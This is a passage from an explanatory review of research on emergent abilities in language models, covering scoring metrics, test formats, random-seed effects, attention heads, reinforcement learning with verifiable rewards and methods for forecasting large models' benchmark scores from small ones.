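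Du and colleagues conclude that an improvement counts only once the score drops below 0.75, the score for a guess spread evenly over the options. They apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had made the jumps disappear. If the published scores are averages over the options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest model beat guessing on those tasks. The smooth curves would then mostly show the small models' confidence becoming better matched to their accuracy. The objection is good, but it depends on how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated their scores, which Du and colleagues had to infer from a graph.

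### Knowing the answer and picking the letter

Part of the MMLU threshold comes from the test's format. The usual test lists four options labelled A to D, and the model must answer with a letter. A model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" could still fail because it has not learned to reply with a letter. A cloze test leaves out the list. The tester puts each answer after the question in turn and checks which one the model gives the highest probability, usually with some correction for length.

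In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats at many points in the training of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo. With letters, its performance on MMLU looked random for roughly the first 400 billion tokens. With the cloze format, it was above chance early on. Later, the lettered format gave much higher scores. On a set of school science questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with the cloze format. The cloze format is therefore better at detecting weak knowledge but underrates strong models.

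In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 models and found, as Du and colleagues had, that the MMLU jump remained under the Brier score. They then taught the older models the format by training them on questions from other multiple-choice tests. Before this training, scores rose above chance at around 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After training on 64,000 examples, they did so at around 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute. A straight line against the logarithm of compute now explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. GSM8K scores changed similarly after training on other maths problems.

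These results help to reconcile the two camps. A continuous metric does not remove the MMLU jump because the test also requires answering by letter, a skill that models without special practice acquire rather late. A similar pattern appears outside exams. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), a study of the same OLMo family, found that a model did better on analogies early in training when it had to choose between completions than when it had to produce one. But users rarely set the easiest version of a task. An AI tutor has to find a pupil's mistake and explain it in conversation, so knowledge that only a sensitive test can detect won't help the pupil much.

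### Learning from the examples in the prompt

A separate critique concerns where the abilities come from. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue that few-shot prompts confound the tests, because a model can pick up a task from the solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A high score may therefore measure how well the model follows a pattern it has just seen rather than an independent ability to reason. They developed a theory that accounts for these prompting effects and tested it in more than 1,000 experiments. They concluded that the supposed emergent abilities result from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

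Krakauer and colleagues add that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, makes larger models better at using their prompts, which can also look like a new ability. Researchers can control for this by removing the examples from the prompt and testing which abilities remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists this control among the checks that researchers should make before claiming emergence, along with varying the prompts, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump.

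The critique is a useful warning against reading too much into a score, but it doesn't explain why larger models would be better at learning from examples, or whether that skill grows gradually or has a threshold of its own. In-context learning also cannot by itself explain the pattern that Du and colleagues found. Their trivia and reading-comprehension tests used solved examples too, yet scores on those tests improved from the start, while scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed flat. The harder tests may demand more from the examples, but then much of the explanation is the difficulty of the tests. Memorization is not a complete explanation either, because few of GPT-3's three-digit sums appeared in its training text.

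For a tutor or an assistant, the distinction may not matter much. A model that can mark an exercise the way a teacher does after reading three marked examples is useful, whatever psychologists would call the skill. The distinction matters more when the situation is unlike anything in the prompt or the training text, for example when a pupil makes a mistake that the teacher's examples do not cover.

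### Absent, sudden or unpredictable

The simplest claim about emergence, that small models lack an ability that large ones have, holds up against most of these criticisms. Schaeffer and colleagues did find traces of arithmetic in small models, but, as Wei essentially replies, a model that gets one sum in 3,000 right cannot do sums in any sense a user would recognise. The experiments on test formats are stronger evidence against the claim, because they show that a model may have knowledge well before a standard test detects it. Lu and colleagues mostly dispute what large models have gained. They accept that the gain is real, but describe it as skill with prompts, memory and language rather than new reasoning abilities.

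Schaeffer and colleagues' work most weakens the claim that the jumps are sudden. Scoring probably accounts for much of the steepness of many jumps on exact-answer tests, and Du and colleagues' results support a delayed start more than an abrupt leap. But metrics don't explain everything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports that sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. Zhao and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds can stay split between success and failure even on a continuous metric.

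Unpredictability is the hardest to settle, because a smooth curve helps only if someone can extend it and convert the result into a score people care about. Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence of anyone doing so. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and others found a reason this is difficult. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question on which a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 40%. The model is right if the other 60% is spread evenly, with 20% on each wrong option, but wrong if it all sits on one of them.

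A forecaster therefore has to predict, for each question, the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. In a school science test, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of the harder questions. Once the researchers compared it with the probabilities of the other options, that share dropped to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score, the continuous metric that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, did little to make multiple-choice results easier to predict. Other methods have since done better on some tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which measures very small chances of success precisely enough to predict a larger model's chances from those of small models.

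## Controlled training experiments: random seeds, attention and reinforcement learning

A jump on a published scaling curve could come from the extra parameters, from a change in the training text or from luck. To tell these apart, researchers train small models repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. The simplest thing to change is the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

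### Same size, different seed

Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to add long numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. A model can use methods that work at the lengths it was trained on but fail on longer numbers, so the test showed which runs had learned a more general procedure.

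At many model sizes, some runs did well on the longer sums and others did badly, with few in between, even though they had the same design and the same kind of training data. Larger models did well more often.

This alone can produce a jump in an ordinary scaling curve. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 2%, and that the chance of success rises steadily across five model sizes. Two developers each train one model of each size.

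| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 11% | 28% | 46% | 64% | 81% |
| Developer A's scores | 2% | 2% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Developer B's scores | 2% | 90% | 2% | 90% | 90% |

Developer A sees a clear case of emergence, and developer B sees noise. With these invented chances, a developer has a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump, at any model size, and a 41% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. The average rises almost in a straight line, but neither developer would guess this.

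The real addition models behaved similarly. The most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. So the jump is real for a particular model, which either can or can't add the longer numbers, but the size at which it happens depends partly on chance.

In the series where Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers, highly successful runs did appear abruptly, at three layers. This was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the smallest model that can learn a skill may be much smaller than the one in which somebody first notices it.

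### Why a softer metric does not merge the clusters

Zhao and colleagues re-scored the addition models with a continuous measure, because exact-match scoring turns a small difference in digit accuracy into a large difference in score and so could have created the two clusters. For each sum, they took the loss on the digit that the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the sums. The worst digit matters because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, and an average over 40 digits would hide it. If the runs had differed only by degree, their losses should have formed a single cluster, but they still formed two at the sizes where accuracy had split.

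The researchers found a similar split in real language models, using a method that takes less computation than training from scratch. They took models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture (an appendix gives 20 for the larger model). When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 500-million-parameter models scored near zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero while others scored 25%, the level expected from guessing, or more. Above 20%, every run scored around the guessing level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level at 10%.

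A score near zero on a four-option exam means that the model isn't giving valid answers, so these clusters mostly separate runs that learned the format from runs that didn't. But the split also appeared in the loss on the answers, whereas the loss on ordinary text had a single smooth peak across runs. This suggests that a threshold in average loss, like the one Du and colleagues reported, can't be used to predict which individual runs will have a skill.

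A larger model can also fail more completely than a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Three-layer models scored around 70% almost regardless of seed. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

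In a counting task, average accuracy fell as models got wider, then rose again. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but over part of the range of widths, fewer runs succeeded. This could explain some of the dips before a jump that Wei found hard to reconcile with the scoring explanation.

Forecasting an ability therefore requires estimating both the chance that a run acquires it and how well a successful run will do. Developers of the largest models can't afford 200 runs to make these estimates. If a company retrains a tutoring model and changes only the random seed, a skill near the threshold could disappear, so a school that uses it has reason to test the new version.

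### What attention heads do

The seed experiments show that runs differ, but not what a successful run has learned. One answer involves attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in nearly all current language models. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then passes on information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern. Each layer has many heads, and training determines which kinds of tokens each head weights most heavily.

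Two attention heads can work together to continue a repeated phrase. Suppose a story mentions a Mrs Fenwick, whose name consists of the tokens "Fen" and "wick", and "Fen" has just appeared again. A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it, so the model's internal record for "wick" includes the fact that it followed "Fen". A head in a later layer uses that record to attend from the new "Fen" to the earlier "wick", and makes "wick" more likely as the next token. Researchers call the later head an induction head. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short stretch of training in which models also become much better at learning from their prompts.

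In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for more cases like this in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies (checkpoints) from throughout training. They used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The tasks were simple: repeating a string, completing a word that had occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

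On the string task, all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at very different times. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous metric, so the scoring rule can't explain the jump.

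### Moving an ability to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention caused the change. They took the last checkpoint before the ability appeared, gave it the same prompt, and replaced only the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the next checkpoint. Replacing up to 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints in the probability of the correct answer. Replacing a single head wasn't enough, which makes sense if the task needs one head to track the previous token and another to copy.

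The heads were selected by their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was bound to follow. The experiment also made the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier. But it shows that the older model could already do most of the other computation the task required, and that it failed because it didn't attend to the right parts of the prompt.

Finding that place can be hard even when the rest of the task is easy. In one artificial task, a small model had to work out whether certain positions in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. With eight relevant positions out of 16, it made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged its attention towards the correct positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Models learned this with short rows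 but made no progress with rows of 512 cells, although the rule was equally simple. The same kind of nudge removed the delay.

Adding attention heads sped up learning on both artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues think each head searches separately for a useful pattern. This may explain why success is random but more likely in larger models. If every head had an independent 5% chance of finding the pattern, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 32 heads 81% of the time. The real process is more complicated because heads have to cooperate, but the calculation illustrates how a steady increase in size could make an abrupt change more likely.

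*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build up internal features before they suddenly master a whole task. This differs from grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. If useful abilities also develop from such features, developers might detect the features before any test score changes.

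### Skills in discrete units

If individual skills arrive abruptly, why does the overall loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they called quanta. Each is a fact, a procedure or some other basic skill that a model either has or lacks. Models learn the most frequently useful ones first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If k is a skill's rank, the share of predictions that need it is

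p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

A model that has learned the first n skills still does badly on the predictions that need one of the others. Adding up the frequencies of all the missing skills gives

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^(−α)

where L_n is its loss and L_∞ the loss of a model with every skill. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law. With α equal to 1, for example, a model with the top 10 skills lacks the one it needs for about 5.8% of predictions, and a model with the top 100 for about 0.6%. As Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out, a sudden gain on such a small share of the text barely changes the average.

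To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss declined smoothly. This shows that the theory can work when the data have this structure.

The results for language are less clear. When Michaud and colleagues compared the Pythia models' losses on individual tokens, some losses dropped at one model size, but most improved at several. They interpret the gradual improvements as predictions that use several skills at once. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a sudden improvement can count as one skill and a gradual improvement as many. The theory therefore needs independent evidence about the individual skills, and Baherwani and colleagues provide some. They found that continuing a numbered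 list, one of the skills Michaud and colleagues had identified in Pythia, appeared abruptly, along with new attention patterns.

The seed experiments don't fit the theory as well. In its simplest version, a model's size determines how many skills it learns, and all models learn them in the same order. Runs of the same size should then have the same skills, but they don't. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory predicts well how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. It proposes an alternative "domino" model, which predicts the same exponent for model size and training steps, but doesn't present this as a full account either.

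*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds prerequisites to the theory. The time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given the skills the model has already learned, divided by the share of examples that require it. On 64 artificial tasks, the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall on a single task. In another experiment, the order in which the network learned tasks depended on how often each appeared. With one mixture, it mostly learned basic tasks before the compound tasks that built on them. When the compound tasks were much more common, it learned most of them first, apparently by a direct shortcut. Two models with the same score may therefore have reached it in different ways.

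### Reward for a correct answer

Pretraining is no longer the only stage at which abilities appear. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each final answer against the known solution or runs the code through tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each reward r with the others for the same problem:

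advantage = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

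The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. They rewarded correct answers and the required layout, and did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

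The model's answers also grew much longer. The model began to check its work and try alternative methods, and at one point in training it suddenly started using the word "wait" more often. Guo and colleagues called this an "aha moment" and presented it as a sign that sophisticated reasoning can develop through rewards alone. They also concluded that pretrained models already have considerable potential for it, which is close to what their later critics argue.

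This first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was poorly suited to a role such as tutoring because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce the final DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, further training on writing and other tasks, and a second round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness. R1-Zero already had most of the final model's mathematical ability. The final model scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero, but 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%.

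### One attempt or many

Did the rewards create new abilities, or did they make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally? Researchers usually approach this by giving the base model, the one from before reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

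pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, this is 5% for one attempt, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. A model that looks hopeless on an ordinary test may therefore solve nearly everything if it can keep trying. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and two models can change places as k increases, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
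|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using several model families with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model's results on one set of test problems changed with longer training.

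| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly directs a model towards solutions it could already produce, and can make it stop finding others.

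A model given hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by accident, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems that the models had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where guessed code rarely passes all the tests.

Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, so it had apparently gained methods that the base model lacked. This matters for tracking where an ability might turn up, because a small, cheap model can acquire it from a larger one.

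The usefulness of many attempts depends on the role. A pupil usually sees an AI tutor's first explanation and can't tell which of 256 is right, so the rise in pass@1 matters most. An AI research assistant that writes computer-checkable proofs can discard its failures automatically, so a loss of breadth may make it worse at that job.

### The case for better use of existing skills

Several experiments from 2026 support Yue and colleagues' view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from the model learning to put its answer where the marking program checked for it. But another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% under a lenient rule that largely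 ignored formatting, so longer training did improve reasoning somewhat.

*Select and Improve* (2026) used artificial problems that a model could solve by reasoning either forwards or backwards, with one direction better for each type of problem. Models that had seen only one direction before reinforcement learning improved on problems suited to that direction and hardly at all on the others. A model that had seen both directions chose between them at random at first. During reinforcement learning, it learned to pick the better one for each problem, but it did not learn a new method.

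The most detailed evidence comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the answers but compared its preferred next token with the trained model's at every step. Where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's choice. This combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Using the base model's top choice at such positions gave only 14.7%, even when the opening word matched the trained model's.

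Much of this came from small changes. The trained model nearly always started with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Given 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, so it kept more of the base model's variety.

Zhang and colleagues' result shows that the base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but not that the remaining 4% is trivial. Each borrowed token changes everything that follows, and the answers became almost twice as long. A chess player who knows every rule still loses by choosing badly at the few decisive moments, and knowing what to do at those moments is arguably a skill of its own.

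### The case for new abilities

The main objection to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped too early or used the wrong problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite two replies from 2025. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged training enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning taught models to combine operations they had previously known only separately. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan's experiment started from a large pretrained model, whose pretraining data may already have included similar combinations.

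They avoided that problem by creating an artificial language and controlling everything the model saw. The model first learned single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to one symbol, and it received a reward only if its answer was correctly formatted and ended in the correct symbol. A limit of 256 tokens left too little room to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

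Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, so they saw how the model improved. It first got better at single steps, then started to combine them, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these valid shortcuts on other problems.

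Training only on successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning. That method copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it can discourage steps that appear more often in failed attempts. The model developed shortcuts only if its earlier training had often included several reductions in a row. Training with equally frequent but more scattered reductions did not produce shortcuts.

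The result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved these problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it was tested on 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. It also applied one kind of shortcut correctly on seven of nine circuits, although its training had neither demonstrated nor required that shortcut.

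This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure, but the token limit partly explains the result. On the harder problems, the model could already do the individual steps but couldn't fit them all within the limit, so it needed a shorter method. Finding one is a real gain, but it isn't the same as solving a kind of problem whose steps were beyond the model.

The view that training creates new abilities and the view that it only strengthens existing ones are closer than they sound. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, independently. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, so in a test with 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly fail every time. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. The model could already perform each step some of the time, but for practical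 purposes the whole solution is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on parts the model can already solve builds up complex solutions that were absent before.

Reinforcement learning is hard to start on problems the model never solves, because they give it no reward to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training doesn't extend a model's limits, and proposes an ordered curriculum as a remedy. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model also had a sort of curriculum, since 60% of its training problems were short enough to solve step by step.

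Short training runs on familiar mathematics seem mostly to make existing skills more reliable, while longer runs, or tasks that reward combining steps, can produce procedures that the base model almost never uses. In both cases, the base model must already have suitable component skills.

### From small models to frontier ones

Small models are good for establishing causes. Researchers can repeat a run 200 times, inspect all the training data or replace a few attention patterns, none of which outsiders can do with a frontier model. The experiments leave little doubt that an ability can appear abruptly on a continuous metric, or that two models trained with the same recipe can learn different things.

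These experiments can't show at what size a particular ability will appear in a frontier model. The Pythia models in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Even within this range, the random seed mattered less as models grew, and all ten runs of the larger ones learned to repeat a string. A frontier model would presumably learn such basic skills whatever its seed. The seed should matter most for skills that a model can only just learn, which are also the ones people want to forecast.

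Broad abilities may also improve more smoothly than the small tasks suggest. Baherwani and colleagues found that different examples of the same copying task became solvable at different times, although the model used many of the same attention heads for them. A score averaged over many examples would hide some of the jumps on individual examples. Tutoring draws on many skills, from arithmetic to judging what a pupil has misunderstood, so it is more likely to improve gradually than suddenly, unless a single missing skill holds back the rest.

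The limits found in reinforcement learning are even less certain to carry over. Yue and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for 450 steps and left open whether much more training would take it past the base model. They also suggested that models might go further by acting repeatedly in an environment and learning from the results, as agents do. Released models have improved faster since reasoning models arrived, but the gains could be new abilities or greater reliability.

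Nearly all of this work concerns problems whose answers a program can check. A program can check a maths tutor's final answer, but not whether the explanation helped a particular pupil, and it cannot reliably mark an AI companion's reply to someone who is lonely. DeepSeek had to add other kinds of training to make R1 a good conversational assistant, and the experiments on mathematics and code provide little evidence about how much that training can achieve.

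## Predicting large models' abilities from small ones

Researchers can test whether an ability is predictable. They fit a formula to the results of small models, use it to forecast a larger model's score, and compare the forecast with the real score. An accurate forecast shows that the ability was predictable, but an inaccurate one doesn't prove that it was unpredictable, because a better method might have worked.

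OpenAI made an early forecast of this kind for GPT-4, released in 2023. It fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated over a thousandfold increase in compute to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. This average can improve smoothly while a model still fails most of the time. But zero has no logarithm, so the method needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even as the average improved.

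### From compute to loss to score

Many later forecasts first use a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss from its training compute, then convert that loss into a task score.

The first step can work very well. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered a forecast of the final loss before training its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *About Delphi* (2026), the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, although the training run used 300 times as much compute as the forecast did.

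The second step often uses this formula:

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

Here y is the task score and x is the validation loss, the model's average loss on text kept out of its training. Researchers choose the constants a, b and c to fit the small models' results. When y is accuracy, a is negative and c is positive, so the score rises as the loss falls. In this invented example, a is −0.03, b is 0.95, c is 1, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%.

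| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.12 |
| Task score | 35% | 52% | 63% | 70% |

A developer who had trained only the first three models could calculate the last column before paying for the fourth. Researchers call this linear scaling because the scores form a straight line when plotted against exp(c · x).

### Eighteen tasks out of 46

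Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often real tasks behave like this. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns, which these invented scores illustrate:

| Pattern | Scores of five models, smallest first |
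|---|---|
| Predictable | 20%, 32%, 42%, 50%, 56% |
| Inverse | 50%, 46%, 41%, 35%, 30% |
| Nonmonotonic | 40%, 33%, 28%, 37%, 52% |
| Noisy | 20%, 41%, 29%, 55%, 44% |
| Trendless | 25%, 27%, 24%, 26%, 25% |
| Breakthrough | 2%, 2%, 3%, 30%, 71% |

The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using their scores on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when scores were plotted against loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when the same scores were plotted against loss on computer code. The order probably reversed because RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so its models have a lower loss on code without necessarily being better at conversation.

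Whether a study finds a trend can also depend on the test's format and the range of models used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores followed a clean trend in one study but fell and rose in another, which used fewer answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39% is therefore not an estimate of how many abilities are predictable in general. Some of the irregular tasks might look regular with more models or a better test, and some of the 18 might be harder to forecast than they seem, because a curve can fit the small models closely and still miss the large one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* gives an example from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. A formula based on loss fitted the early checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter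 model well but overestimated its final accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

### Leaving out the loss

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the two-step method adds the errors of one step to those of the other. They predict accuracy directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. Suppose α is 0.25 and a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP scores 30%. The formula then gives scores of 2% with a hundredth of that compute, 12% with a tenth, 51% with ten times as much, and 68% with a hundred times as much. A simple power law can produce the slow start and steep rise of a typical emergence graph.

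Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and forecast scores on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, the benchmark with the largest error. In a separate comparison, they report an average error of 1.5 points for their method and 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

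These errors are small, but the forecasts extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with 300 for Marin's loss forecast. The fits also left out any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. The method can therefore predict how fast an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when it will first appear.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, predicted scores with a small neural network instead of a fixed formula. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs, including each model's scores over time and its probabilities for individual tokens. From the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run, with an average error of 2.0 points. A standard S-shaped formula had an average error of 3.6 points, even with the true future loss as input. The network's uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, since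 ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 78% of the time.

### Reading an expert's solution

The proxy-metrics study looks for signs of ability in how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. The researchers might check, for example, whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely predictions. They then average the results, often giving more weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones. A model that cannot solve an equation may still assign a high probability to the correct next line when given the lines before it.

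Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gave 80 proxy metrics. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers picked a proxy that worked well on early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, then used it to predict accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. On five of the ten benchmarks, though, one of the older methods was more accurate.

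This test followed a single model through its training, so it doesn't show that the same curves would connect a small model to a large one. The proxies are more immediately useful for choosing training text. The best proxy correctly ranked more than 85% of pairs of text collections, using models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute.

### When every small model scores zero

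A formula based on scores has nothing to fit if every small model scores near zero, which is the classic case of emergence. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by giving the models help. They show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and measure its accuracy at different levels of help. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token.

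Accuracy rose smoothly with help, even for models that scored almost nothing without it. More help also had much the same effect as more compute, so a single formula could cover both. A simplified version is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

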